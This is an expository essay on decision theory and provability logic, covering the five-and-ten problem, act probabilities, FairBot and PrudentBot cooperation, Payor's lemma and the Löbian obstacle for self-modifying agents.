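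*5 dollars is better than 10 dollars* makes a related proposal, in which the agent numbers its decisions with an internal counter and reasons about how a similar agent would act. This handles the choice between the two notes. But if the similar agent differs only in the decision with that number, the predictor's copy of the agent in Newcomb's problem stays the same, and taking both boxes looks better.

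The chicken rule is a bigger problem for an enacting agent than for other agents. Enacting a proposition means making it true in response to a proof of it, while the chicken rule says to make it false, so the agent can't do both for the same proposition. Applying the rule only to actions hardly helps. If being in a certain state determines what the agent returns, a proof that it will be in that state is also a proof of its action. The agent could still enact states that don't determine its action, such as an entry in a log that it never reads, but those are rarely worth deciding on.

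### Probabilities for one's own acts

Philosophers debated a similar question long before anyone wrote these programs. Spohn stated the principle "no probabilities for acts" in 1977. On this view, a model of a decision should contain only what is relevant to it, which excludes the agent's beliefs about which act it will choose. The agent forms an intention from its desires and its other beliefs. It may then believe that it will do what it intends, but that belief played no part in forming the intention. Isaac Levi supported the principle with the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction".

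Spohn later restricted the principle. People can predict their future decisions much as they predict other people's, by asking what it would be rational to do, and Spohn's reflexive models assign probabilities to the agent's own acts. So the principle counts against proof before choice, at least when the proof is supposed to be a reason for the choice, but not against self-prediction in general. It is also less strict than the chicken rule, because Spohn's agent may know what it will do once it has formed an intention, while Nisan's can never prove it. A defender of enactment could accept Spohn's principle and argue that the ranking in the agent's code is already the intention, and that the proof is the belief that follows from it.

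The opposing view is that an agent must sometimes take its own likely behaviour into account. In *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, Joyce (2009) argues for this with a case from Andy Egan. You can shoot at a bad king or do nothing. You gain 10 if you hit him, lose 10 if you miss, and get 0 if you do nothing. There is a 30% chance that you have a brain lesion that makes people miss. Of those with the lesion, 70% shoot, compared with 10% of everyone else.

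At first, shooting has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. But deciding to shoot is evidence of the lesion, which raises its probability to 75% and lowers the value of shooting to −5. Deciding not to shoot lowers the probability to 12.5% and raises the value of shooting to 7.5. Each decision therefore makes the other option look better, as with the programs that respond to a belief by making it false.

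Joyce answers that you shouldn't act on your first estimate, because it leaves out evidence you already have, that you are inclined to shoot. You should revise your probabilities for your acts, recalculate, and repeat until nothing changes. This happens when the lesion has a probability of one half and both acts are worth 0. The probability of shooting is then 60% if you hold fixed what each act indicates about the lesion, and 40% if you hold fixed how the lesion affects behaviour. Joyce prefers the second but admits having no principled argument against the first.

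This is a good argument against banning self-prediction, but it gives little support to the idea that an agent can prove what it will do before it chooses, because in Egan's case you never become certain of either act. Joyce also says that once deliberation has settled, the probabilities measure how strongly you are motivated towards each act rather than simply predicting your choice, and Levi's supporters could fairly call that a concession.

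An agent choosing between a $5 note and a $10 note could use one of Joyce's update rules, which multiplies the probability of each act by its value and divides by the average value. If the agent starts out undecided, the probability of taking the $10 rises from 0.50 to 0.67, 0.80 and 0.89, and approaches 1. The agent harmlessly becomes certain that it will take the $10. If it starts out certain that it will take the $5, the probability of taking the $10 is 0, and multiplication can't raise it. But the agent still knows that the $10 is worth more, and under Joyce's conditions it may not act on such a state of mind.

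In Joyce's theory, an agent can know what an act would be worth even when it is certain that it will do something else, because the act's value is calculated from hypotheses about what the act would cause, and that certainty doesn't undermine them. An "if" sentence in PA gives no information about what an act would cause once PA has refuted the sentence's premise. The five-and-ten problem therefore requires both a proof of one's own choice and a way of valuing the alternatives that fails when such a proof exists. The chicken rule removes the proof, but a better account of what the alternatives would lead to might make the rule unnecessary.

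### Certain, but still up to the agent

*Prediction and Decision* defends certainty about one's own choices more directly. It distinguishes an outcome that is certain from one that is impervious to one's decisions. Someone with a 30% chance of developing a genetic illness may be unable to affect that chance, so the outcome is uncertain but impervious. Someone who knows they will accept a job offer is certain of the outcome, but it still depends on their decision, and it would be unreasonable for them not to make one.

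One objection is that a person who is certain of their own choice is certain only because they have already decided. The paper replies with an example of trusting someone else's prediction. A close friend is confident that you will adopt a child, and you trust their judgement even though you don't yet fully see the reasons. You don't need to set the prediction aside as you come to see the reasons for yourself. According to the paper, predicting your own choice is a problem only when you expect to do something other than what you want yourself to do, like a procrastinator who knows they will never write a review.

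On this account, the five-and-ten agent treats its choice as impervious when it isn't. This supports the diagnosis of careless code and counts against any general ban on self-prediction. But the argument depends on the person still being able to see what not adopting would involve. A proof-based agent loses this ability when it loses its uncertainty, so the paper's conclusion doesn't yet apply to it.

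In the discussion under *Are agent-action-dependent beliefs underdetermined by external reality?*, one commenter suggests that some systems choose actions by choosing beliefs. On this view, the system's computation settles which belief is true only after settling which belief to hold, so evidence could not show which is true before then. The original poster is drawn to the idea that to decide is to learn which world one lives in, so that beliefs about one's own acts need no special treatment.

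The author's view fits the two notes better than the commenter's, because the code provides all the evidence needed and allows only one answer. The commenter's description fits programs with stored beliefs, where several lists of beliefs could each turn out accurate. But the five-and-ten agent has no false beliefs. It learns which world it is in and still takes the $5. Beliefs about one's own acts are ordinary truths, but that doesn't make them safe to act on.

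### Options as mental states

Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, considers whether agents who choose among inner states can be certain of those states even when they can't be certain of their outward acts. An option's description mustn't include anything the agent is unsure of. Suppose you find berries that are probably poisonous but may be blueberries. If "eat a blueberry" were one of your options, its expected value would ignore the risk of poison. Even "raise my arm" assumes that the arm isn't paralysed. Several philosophers have therefore taken options to be decisions or intentions.

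Schwarz thinks they are on the right track but haven't gone far enough. A marksman who adjusts a rifle to the wind is choosing among thousands of slightly different postures and couldn't describe the decision that leads to any one of them. People can also be unsure what they have decided. Schwarz gives each *control state*, the inner state that directs behaviour, a tag in the agent's system of probabilities. The tag doesn't describe anything. When deliberation selects a tag, the agent becomes certain of it, and a reliable mechanism puts the agent into the corresponding state. A robot might learn from experience that after selecting a certain tag it moves left 80% of the time and otherwise stays where it is.

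This gives some support to treating states as decision targets. An agent that becomes certain of a tag, and thereby enters a state, does much the same thing as one that enacts a belief. But Schwarz makes the tags logically independent of all ordinary propositions, so an agent can't deduce from its source code which one it will select. Löb's theorem therefore doesn't apply, and the agent doesn't need a chicken rule. A state proposition, by contrast, describes the contents of memory, and the agent may be able to prove it from the code. Schwarz's model thus allows certainty at the moment of choice but excludes proof before it. The tags' independence also means that the agent has to learn what they do, which it can't if it decides only once, with no input.

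Schwarz also denies that every mental state is an option. People can't decide to believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, even though having that belief would only take a change in their mental state. A program can add any sentence to its list of beliefs if its code allows it. Even so, in Schwarz's terms the option would be the control state that triggers the addition, and the belief would only be its result. Schwarz has to set aside cases where the agent can't make one of the decisions it is considering, for instance because a demon would strike it down first. The W and R program had the same problem with the unreachable state V.

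### Imperfect self-knowledge

Other philosophers doubt that inner states are any easier to know than outward acts. Isaacs and Levinstein argue in *Decision Theory without Luminosity* that agents can't reliably identify their own probabilities, utilities or available acts. Nobody can feel the difference between a confidence of 0.523924357 and one of 0.523924358. Someone who bends down to pick up $100 may find, when their back gives out, that picking up the money was never an available act.

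Mistakes of this kind can cost money. Jane's probability for rain is either 0.6 or 0.4, and she thinks the two are equally likely. She can buy either or both of two tickets at 25 cents each. One pays a dollar if it rains and her probability is 0.4, and the other pays a dollar if it stays dry and her probability is 0.6. If her probability is 0.6, she values the first ticket at 30 cents and the second at 20, so she buys only the first, which can't pay out because her probability isn't 0.4. If it is 0.4, she buys only the second, which can't pay out either, so she loses 25 cents in both cases.

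Isaacs and Levinstein recommend what they call self-confident decision theories. These calculate expected utility directly from the agent's actual probabilities, utilities and available acts, as if the agent were certain of them, whether or not it knows what they are. Jane would then buy only the ticket that can still pay out, because whichever probability she has, the calculation values that ticket at 40 cents and the other at nothing. However, such agents may be unable to understand their own behaviour. To gain a nickel, one of them would bet its life on being in exactly the mental state it is in, while expecting to die. Isaacs and Levinstein reply that an agent that doesn't know its own mind can't fully understand the advice of ordinary decision theory either.

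This argument against relying on self-prediction in general is strong for people and for robots with imperfect access to their own workings, but weaker for a program that can read its source code exactly. Such a program may not know its later states, but if it proves that it will enter W, it isn't guessing, unless the hardware fails. The remedy also suggests that an agent can use its own state without representing it, just as the one-line program "enter W" gets its 10 without any beliefs.

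However, self-confidence can bring back the five-and-ten problem. An agent's decision rule, together with its probabilities, utilities and available acts, normally determines what it will do. If the agent is certain of the rule and calculates as if it were also certain of the other three, it gives every act except the one it will choose a probability of 0. In a version of the theory that values an act by the outcomes expected *given* that act, the alternatives then have no defined value.

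One possible test of these designs is to tell the agent truthfully, before it deliberates, what it will do, and see whether it still does it. With the two notes, the program that has T at the top of its list passes, and so does Joyce's agent. Nisan's agent fails by design, since it would return 5 if it could start from the axiom "agent() returns 10". Modal UDT also fails if it tries the $5 first, because the axiom lets it prove that taking the $5 leads to $10. The programs that pass do so because the values they assign to the two notes don't depend on which one they take. An agent that could work out such values for itself in more complex worlds would have no reason to avoid foreseeing its choice.

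## Outcomes that depend on other agents

A program can sometimes enact one of its own later states, but it can't enact an outcome alone if that outcome also depends on another agent. Suppose two people have to carry a sofa upstairs, and let x be the statement that both of them lift. Each person controls only their own lifting, so neither can establish □x → x without also knowing how the other would respond.

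The usual test case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016), each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 3, and the cooperator gets 0. Whatever the other player does, defecting raises a player's own payoff by 1 and lowers the other's by 2. The players here are programs that play once, after reading each other's source code.

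A simple way for a program to cooperate safely is to cooperate only with exact copies of itself. Two such programs form a *program equilibrium*, meaning that neither player would gain by submitting a different program. But adding a comment to one program's code makes both defect.

### FairBot

Barasz and colleagues study a more flexible program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it:

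```
def FairBot(opponent):
    if provable("opponent cooperates with FairBot"):
        return C
    return D
```

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and defects against DefectBot, which always defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, but this is harder to see. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two FairBots would do, and all of them got it wrong at first. Each program's proof search seems to depend on the other's result, so one expects both searches to fail and both programs to defect.

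In fact they cooperate. Call the programs A and B, and let a and b be the statements that they cooperate.

1. □b → a, and □a → b. Each half comes from one program's code.
2. □(a ∧ b) → (□a ∧ □b). A proof that both cooperate contains a proof for each.
3. □(a ∧ b) → (a ∧ b). This combines lines 1 and 2.
4. a ∧ b. This follows from line 3 by Löb's theorem.

Line 3 is the enactment condition for the joint outcome. Each program supplies half of it, and anyone who can read both programs can combine the halves. The joint outcome is therefore a decision target for the pair but not for A alone, because if DefectBot replaced B, b would be false even though A's code would be the same.

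Mutual defection also seems consistent with each program doing what the other does. FairBot and its twin cooperate because FairBot looks for a proof of cooperation and defects by default. By the same four-line argument, a program that looked for a proof of defection and cooperated by default would defect against its twin.

Barasz and colleagues call a program *unexploitable* if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. FairBot is unexploitable as long as PA proves only truths. Its weakness is that it cooperates with CooperateBot, although it could defect and get 3. They therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates if it passes two tests:

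- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1, which is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent, proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, is unexploitable, and defects against CooperateBot. It needs the extra axiom because FairBot defects against DefectBot only if there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA can't rule out such a proof because it can't prove its own consistency, the same limit that stopped the program with the unreachable state V from reaching W. PrudentBot also needs the test against a third program, because a modal agent that checks only how its opponent acts toward it can't achieve mutual cooperation with FairBot unless it also cooperates with CooperateBot.

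### Searches with a limit

These results assume that a program can find a proof of any length. Critch limits each FairBot to proofs of at most k characters. If k is too small for them to complete any proof, both programs defect. For large k they cooperate, because of a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length.

Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f be a computable function that grows fast enough. Suppose the system proves that, for every k, p(k) is true if it has a proof of at most f(k) characters. Then the system proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. For FairBot, p(k) is the statement that two copies with limit k cooperate.

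Critch extends the result to any two "fair" programs. A program is fair if it cooperates whenever it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, provided the proof is no longer than k plus an allowance that grows with the length of the opponent's code. Any two fair programs cooperate with each other once each program's k is large enough, even if different people wrote them in different ways.

The result holds for programs that halt, but such programs may still be far too slow, because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. Even with an alphabet of two symbols, there are about 10³⁰ strings of 100 characters. *Direct construction of proofs in polynomial time* (cousin_it, 2026) proposes that each program construct a proof of the other's cooperation directly, check it, and cooperate if it is valid. This takes polynomial time. A comment under the much older post *AI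 cooperation in practice* had made a similar suggestion, that the programs give each other their proofs so that each only has to check one.

This makes the idea much more practical, but the existence of a short proof no longer guarantees cooperation. An exhaustive search finds any proof within its limit, whereas a program that checks only one candidate defects if that candidate is faulty. Similarly, the behaviour of the program with a stored list of beliefs depended on how sentences got onto the list.

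### Payor's lemma and larger groups

James Payor found another route to cooperation, which doesn't use Löb's theorem. Payor's lemma states that if a system proves □(□x → x) → x, then it proves x. The proof is short:

1. x → (□x → x). This is true by logic alone, since a conditional is true whenever its second half is.
2. □x → □(□x → x). Apply necessitation and distribution to line 1.
3. □(□x → x) → x. This is the assumption.
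4. □x → x. This combines lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x). Line 4 is a theorem, so necessitation applies.
6. x. This follows from lines 3 and 5.

The proof doesn't need a specially built self-referential sentence or the principle that whatever is provable is provably provable. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (Critch, 2023) estimates that proving group cooperation this way takes about 6 lines, compared with about 18 if one has to prove Löb's theorem first.

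Critch's group theorem covers any number of agents, but three are enough to show how it works. Let e be the statement that A, B and C all cooperate. Each agent has its own proof system, which includes PA, and □ᴇ means that all three systems prove something. The agents follow these rules:

- □ᴀ(□ᴇe → e) → a
- □ʙ(□ᴇe → e) → b
- □ᴄ(□ᴇe → e) → c

Each agent cooperates if it can prove the statement "if all three systems prove that the group cooperates, then the group cooperates." Combining the agents' rules gives □ᴇ(□ᴇe → e) → e. Since □ᴇ obeys necessitation and distribution, Payor's lemma applies and e is a theorem. The agents would also cooperate if each just looked for a proof that the other two do, but that proof would have to deal with what A can prove about what B can prove about C, and so on.

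### Belief, trust and shared hopes

In *Comparing Payor & Löb*, Demski calls □x "belief" and □(□x → x) "trust", which is the belief that one's belief in x would be reliable. Agents using Löb's theorem arrange for belief in a good outcome to bring it about, while agents using Payor's lemma arrange for trust to bring it about.

With provability, any x that satisfies one condition also satisfies the other, because trust implies belief by Löb's axiom and the converse holds by line 2 of Payor's proof. Demski is interested in Payor's lemma mainly for forms of belief where Löb's theorem fails.

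The commenter who read □x → x as "hope for x" also argues that a single agent can have its hopes written into its code, while a coalition that forms during the decision must first settle what it hopes for, because its members may never have met and none of them can choose the joint outcome alone. On this reading, □(□x → x) means that the members are coordinating on a tentative hope. The assumption of Payor's lemma means that they endorse that hope, since they would act on it if they found that they shared it.

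The commenter's example is an assurance contract, in which people pledge money to a project on condition that enough others do. Signing such a contract is easier than donating unconditionally. Payor's lemma corresponds to the fact that if everyone signs, the project gets its funding.

An assurance contract, though, names the project in advance and has an organiser who counts the signatures and collects the money. Critch's agents have no organiser, but their code already defines what counts as cooperation. Demski likewise points out that Critch's strategy works for a known game but doesn't specify which joint outcomes an agent should look for in a new one. The lemma explains how a coalition can act on a hope once its members have a candidate outcome, but not how they find one.

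### Whether the proof models a choice

Payor avoided Löb's theorem because he thought proofs based on it aren't a good model of choosing. He wanted agents to reason correctly about how their actions affect the opponent, see that mutual cooperation is possible, and then choose it. In a 2026 comment, he describes his intended mechanism as "if I activate, will the outcome satisfy some property? if so I activate".

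*Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* (Payor, 2023) expresses this in formulas. One version is a ↔ □(□a → b), where A cooperates if it can prove that its own provable cooperation would lead B to cooperate. For a group, Payor suggests a shared mechanism that activates if it can prove that its own provable activation would lead everyone to cooperate. Each member then only has to check the mechanism. Payor warns that relying on such a mechanism makes a group easier to manipulate if nobody verifies the mechanism properly.

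The forum post *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* (March 2026) calls the two-player version a "Payorian FairBot" and shows that two of them cooperate. Suppose A defects in some world. Then □a → b isn't provable there, so B defects in a second world, visible from the first, where □a is true. B follows the same rule with the roles swapped, so A defects in a third world, visible from the second, where □b is true. But □a in the second world means A cooperates in every world visible from it, including the third, which is a contradiction.

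This proof goes two worlds deep, which feels right to the author, whose proof for the original FairBot had to go four worlds deep.

In July 2026 the author published a follow-up with the title *My "Payorian FairBot" was just the original FairBot*. A comment under Critch's post had already noted the equivalence in 2023, and it takes only two steps to prove:

- **If b is provable, A cooperates.** A proof of b is also a proof of □a → b, which is what A looks for.
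- **If A cooperates, b is provable.** A cooperates only because it has a proof of □a → b. PA can verify that this proof exists, so it can prove a, and also □a. Together with □a → b, this gives b.

So a ↔ □b, which is FairBot's definition. The same steps derive this from a ↔ □(a → b), Payor's simplest version. cousin_it also uses that formula to model logical causality, with b as the outcome the agent wants. An agent that acts when it can prove that acting would achieve its goal therefore acts exactly when it can prove that the goal will be achieved.

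This weakens Payor's objection, at least as a criticism of what FairBot does. The two programs make the same move against every opponent, even though only one of their proofs mentions consequences. The difference may still matter for how a real program searches. Payor had hoped to get beyond Löb's theorem, but admits at the end of his 2023 post that the core mechanism echoes it. He has since suggested that provability is a poor way to encode the idea, which seems plausible because the encoding makes such different descriptions equivalent.

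*Is there only one FairBot?*, another post from 2026, adds a third equivalent definition and asks whether FairBot is the only unexploitable program that cooperates with itself, among programs that consider only the opponent's behaviour towards them. A commenter working with the language model Claude answers that it is, for programs whose formulas have no box inside another box. Up to equivalence, only four formulas of that kind are unexploitable, and only FairBot's cooperates with itself. The claim fails when formulas can have one box inside another. A program that cooperates exactly when it is provable that the opponent's cooperation is provable (a ↔ □□b) is also unexploitable and cooperates with itself, but it differs from FairBot because PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and defects against this program.

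In the comments on the March post, Payor suggests picturing all these agents in what Sam Eisenstat calls "discursive time", where each box refers to the previous day of an imaginary negotiation. FairBot cooperates today if its opponent cooperated yesterday. On the first day, everything counts as having been true the day before, so two FairBots cooperate then and on every later day.

In this picture, much also depends on the first day (depth 0), where PA counts as inconsistent. transhumanist_atom_understander, who wrote the March post, has come to see this as a fault. *From modal agents to simultaneous proof search* (November 2026) objects to the "otherwise defect" branch because a real program would need an arbitrary point at which to stop searching and defect. It proposes an agent that searches all proofs for either "I should cooperate" or "I should defect" and acts on whichever it finds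 first. If the agent finds neither, it runs forever.

The fair version in *Cooperation with simultaneous proof search* cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates. It defects if it finds a proof that the opponent's defection has an earlier proof than its own. It cooperates with itself and defects against DefectBot but, like FairBot, doesn't exploit CooperateBot. If PA were inconsistent, the fair version's move would depend on the order of its search, whereas FairBot would always cooperate.

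### Proof systems of different strength

Demski objects to cooperation based on Löb's theorem mainly because it is fragile. Whether two agents cooperate can depend on which of two proof systems each of them uses, even though this shouldn't matter much if both agents are confident that both systems are sound.

This objection largely does not apply to FairBot. Barasz and colleagues point out that two FairBots can cooperate while using different proof systems, as long as the systems share a part that is strong enough for Löb's theorem and can prove that both systems contain it. The systems may even contradict each other. A FairBot that uses PA+1 cooperates with one that uses PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, because plain PA proves that they cooperate.

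However, a false axiom makes a FairBot exploitable. An opponent that cooperates exactly when PA is inconsistent will defect, but the FairBot with the false axiom can prove that this opponent cooperates, so the FairBot cooperates and gets nothing.

PrudentBot is more sensitive to its opponent's proof system. Suppose it meets a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1 instead of PA. To pass PrudentBot's second test, PA+1 must prove that this FairBot defects against DefectBot. PA+1 would then have to prove that it contains no proof of DefectBot's cooperation. This would prove its own consistency, which it can't do if it is consistent. PrudentBot therefore defects, and so does the FairBot, because it can't prove that PrudentBot cooperates. Each gets 1, but each would have got 2 if the FairBot had used the weaker system, PA.

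Barasz and colleagues' partial remedy is to use a much stronger system for the second test. PrudentBot then cooperates with more programs and remains unexploitable. PA+2, which adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, would be enough for the FairBot in this example. But a FairBot that used PA+2 would again be one step too strong, so PrudentBot's designer has to guess how strong its opponents will be.

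Demski's objection therefore applies to agents that need to prove something won't happen. FairBot only looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates, and a stronger system can still prove everything a weaker one can. Modal UDT and PrudentBot, however, also rely on some searches failing.

### Uncertain belief

Löb's theorem also fails if belief means having a high probability. Suppose an agent believes whatever it considers more than 90% likely, and it gives x a probability of 10%. If it knows its own probabilities, it knows that it doesn't believe x. It is then certain of "if I believe x, x is true", because it knows the premise is false. So the agent has trust, in Demski's sense, but doesn't believe x, which Löb's theorem would rule out.

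The proof fails at the distribution step. If the agent considers both a → b and a more than 90% likely, it follows only that b is more than 80% likely. Payor's lemma needs distribution only once, in line 2, where the conditional is a theorem. This makes b at least as likely as a, so if a is more than 90% likely, so is b. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma* (Demski, 2023) therefore derives the lemma from two assumptions: the system proves that every theorem has probability 1, and if a → b is a theorem, it proves that b is at least as likely as a. The six lines stay the same, but □ now means "has a probability above c", for some fixed c between 0 and 1.

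*Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* (Kumar, 2023) uses a probabilistic version of Payor's lemma to adapt Critch's group theorem. Suppose three agents have thresholds of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. Each agent cooperates if it assigns a probability above its own threshold to the statement "if our probability that we all cooperate is above 0.9, then we all cooperate". The statement uses the highest threshold because a probability above 0.9 also exceeds the other two. The lemma then implies that all three cooperate.

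It isn't clear that any suitable theory of probability satisfies the assumptions. Demski left open whether they are consistent with the other ordinary rules of probability in a theory that contains sentences about their own probabilities. Kumar answered with a logic that Paul Christiano and others proposed in 2012, which is known to be consistent. But Kumar's argument assumes that a sentence has probability 1 exactly when it is provable. Demski objects that this is false in Christiano's logic, where the sentence "my probability is below 1" must have probability 1 although it is neither true nor provable. Kumar later added a note that calls the post's framing "somewhat confused" but stands by some of its core intuitions. The LessWrong page *Payor's Lemma*, last edited in May 2026, still describes a probabilistic version only as a possibility.

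Even if the assumptions hold, the lemma allows only limited uncertainty. The agents may be unsure whether everyone will cooperate, but it must be *provable* that each of them acts once its threshold is met. An agent that is only 95% sure which program its opponent is running doesn't meet this condition. A commenter on Kumar's post relaxes it by requiring only that agents probably cooperate once their thresholds are met. If three agents each do so with a probability above 0.9, the chance that all three cooperate is above 0.7, whether or not their failures are independent. Demski replies that this shows only that the agents' probabilities favour cooperation, which is evidence about their actual behaviour only if those probabilities are accurate.

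*Probabilistic Logic <> Oracles* points out that Christiano's logic can represent uncertainty only about statements that the system can't prove or disprove. It proposes replacing the logic with reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that report whether a randomised program returns 1 with more than a given probability. They can answer questions even about programs that consult them. The paper is a draft, and its author warns that parts of it are probably wrong.

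A more serious problem follows from Demski's own axioms. To turn the assumptions into a full theory of probability, Demski would add the rule that if a system refutes a statement, it proves that the statement has probability 0. Suppose an agent that follows Kumar's rule plays against DefectBot, and let e be the statement that both cooperate.

1. ¬e is a theorem, because DefectBot always defects.
2. So it is a theorem that e has probability 0, and therefore that the agent doesn't believe e.
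3. "If the agent believes e, then e" is then also a theorem, because its premise is false.
4. The agent gives this conditional a probability of 1, which is above its threshold, so it cooperates.

The agent gets nothing and DefectBot gets 3. This derivation is a reconstruction, but the discussion under Critch's 2023 post came close to the problem. One participant noticed that the agents would also cooperate if they could prove that there was no argument for cooperating, and another called that property "selfless and self-destructive". The answer was that no agent can prove this, since PA can't prove that a statement has no proof, so the property never affects what the agents do. With probabilities, it can, because an agent can easily know that it doesn't believe something.

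One repair is for the agent to cooperate only if it thinks its opponent probably will, so that it defects against DefectBot. But if two such agents meet, certainty that both will cooperate and certainty that both will defect are equally accurate, and the rule doesn't favour either. A FixDT agent would prefer the first, because mutual cooperation has a payoff of 2 instead of 1. However, it can choose only its own probabilities, not its opponent's, and if its opponent has settled on defection, a belief in mutual cooperation is false.

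## Whether a future state can be relied on as well as chosen

A program has far more influence over its later self than over an opponent, because it can write its later self's code. But it may still be unable to justify relying on what its later self concludes.

Suppose a program holds $5. It can bank the money now, or it can leave the decision to its state at step 9,000, by which time it will have seen one of a thousand possible deals. The code that would run at that step is:

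```
def later_self(deal):
    if provable("this deal pays at least $5"):
        accept the deal
    else:
        keep the $5
```

Suppose the program banks the $5 unless it can prove that waiting does at least as well. If it uses PA, it banks the money, even though waiting seems to offer a chance of gain with no risk of loss, since the later self gives up the $5 only for a deal that provably pays as much or more.

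### The Löbian obstacle

The program can read the code above and prove that its later self will either keep the $5 or accept a deal that PA proves to be good enough. If the later self keeps the $5, the program loses nothing by waiting. For the other case, let g be the statement that a particular deal pays at least $5. The program needs □g → g for each of the thousand deals, but by Löb's theorem PA proves this only for deals where it also proves g.

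Suppose deal 17 pays $2. PA can refute g for this deal, so to prove □g → g it would have to prove its own consistency. The program therefore can't rule out that its later self will accept deal 17, and one bad deal in a thousand is enough to stop it from waiting.

An agent that doesn't know which questions its later self will face wants □φ → φ for *every* statement φ. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called the resulting difficulty the Löbian obstacle in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. An agent "tiles" if it approves of successors that share its design, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor.

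The table shows which statements about step 9,000 the program can make true.

| Statement | Can the program's code make it true? | Can PA prove it? |
|---|---|---|
| The later self runs the rule above | yes | yes |
| It accepts only deals that PA proves good enough | yes | yes |
| It rejects deal 17 | yes, with an extra line that rejects deal 17 | only if the code has that line |
| Everything it proves is true | no | no |

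The top row is an ordinary state proposition, which the program can enact. No instruction can make deal 17 pay $5. The bottom row covers every statement the later self might prove. The extra line in the third row helps only with deals the program already knows are bad.

The obstacle concerns proofs that the agent hasn't seen. If each deal were a short program and the later self ran it, PA could prove that this gives the right answer. If the later self searched only proofs up to a fixed length, PA could also prove the required conditionals, but the general way to do so is to check every proof up to that length, which means doing the later self's work in advance. A commenter under the forum post *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* notes that an agent can trust a future self that it can simulate in detail, but not one that will use reasoning it hasn't foreseen.

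### A later policy as part of the environment

AIXI, a standard mathematical model of an ideal agent, assumes that the agent's future versions will maximise expected utility. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring dropped this assumption in 2012. In their model, *space-time embedded intelligence*, a policy describes the agent's state at a given time, and the environment determines the probability of each possible next policy, given all the policies so far. The designer chooses only the initial policy, which must be short enough to run on the available machine.

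Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, argue that an agent choosing its own next version has the same task as the designer. In their simplified model, an action specifies both what the agent does in the world and its next internal state. The agent's next program state is therefore a decision target, and keeping its code unchanged is one option among others.

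Fallenstein and Soares's agent has a fallback action. A component that the agent doesn't fully trust, the *suggester*, can propose a different action, along with a proof that it is at least as good as the fallback. The agent checks the proof and uses the fallback if the proof is invalid. If the suggester proposes an action that creates a successor of the same design, the agent needs a proof that the successor's fallback is at least as good as its own, and a proof that the successor will do at least as well as the successor's fallback. Fallenstein and Soares assume that the environment allows the first proof. Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, gives a similar argument for environments structured as a particular kind of causal graph. The second proof requires trust in the successor's proofs, which leads to the Löbian obstacle.

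The diagonal lemma makes it possible to give the agent an axiom stating that whatever its own system proves is true, but adding this axiom makes the system inconsistent. The system then proves, among other things, that every action is at least as good as the successor's fallback, which would make the fallback the worst action available.

Fallenstein and Soares also show informally how this much trust can go wrong. An agent wants to press a button eventually, and doesn't care when. If it doesn't press the button now, it will face the same choice at the next step. It reasons that its later self will either press the button or have found an argument that the button will still be pressed eventually, so it concludes that it can safely wait. Every later self reasons in the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. They call this the *procrastination paradox*. Christiano's probabilistic logic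 has almost the same problem.

An agent that uses ordinary set theory without the extra axiom can't justify waiting, so it presses the button by default. The Löbian obstacle therefore also protects the agent. It protects the program with the $5 too, since that program misses every good deal but a faulty proof never leads it to take a bad one.

One partial solution is a series of proof systems, each with axioms stating that the system below it is sound. An agent that uses the seventh system can approve a successor that uses the sixth, but after seven rewrites it reaches the bottom of the series. Fallenstein found an infinite series of sound systems in which each system proves the next one sound, so the agent never runs out of systems. These proofs cover only statements of the form "for every time t, P is true up to t", where a computer can check the claim for any given t. "The AI never destroys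 the world" can take this form. Comparisons of total discounted utility can too, provided the utilities and discount factors are computable.

An agent of this kind can rely on conclusions it hasn't itself proved yet, as long as they have the right logical form. "I press the button at some time" doesn't have this form, so the restricted trust doesn't justify putting off the press forever.

### Trust without proof

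*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that there was never an obstacle. It points out that no agent, including a human, can prove that its own reasoning is sound, yet humans go on reasoning. An agent that acts on proofs in a logic L must already believe, outside L, that what L proves is true of its surroundings. This belief applies to proofs in L from any source, including the agent's later self. The belief might be wrong, as when a chess program that lacks the castling rule draws false conclusions about a game, so the agent should test it against experience.

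The main critic in the comments asks what such an agent would do differently. If the belief becomes part of the logic, the agent reasons in a stronger system, L′, which lets it trust L but not L′. It then can't trust a later self that also reasons in L′. If the belief stays outside the logic and doesn't change the agent's reasoning, the critic calls it "a talisman which the agent keeps in its back pocket".

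The author replies that both selves could reason in L′ while accepting only proofs in L. The critic answers that this makes the later self less capable, and that the earlier self still can't prove that delegating is safe if it follows the same restriction. The author rejects the critic's definition of trust because, under it, an agent doesn't even trust itself. The critic later returns to the discussion and admits to stubbornly insisting on a definition that forces the obstacle, but still doesn't understand the proposal.

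I think the critic was right to ask for a design. In the example with the deals, a programmer can give the program the extra axiom □φ → φ for every φ, where □ still means provable in plain PA. The program can then prove that waiting is safe. But its later self uses plain PA, so the later self can't approve a third self in the same way. This is the descending series of systems again. The programmer could instead write "wait" into the code and leave out the approval step. The program would do well, as the one-line program "enter W" did, but the programmer, rather than the program, would have decided to trust the later self.

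Another post, *A cheating approach to the tiling agents problem*, describes an agent that reproduces itself by quining. Its author finds this unsatisfactory and suspects it is only a trick, but can't say exactly which principle would rule it out.

### Agents with no reason to change themselves

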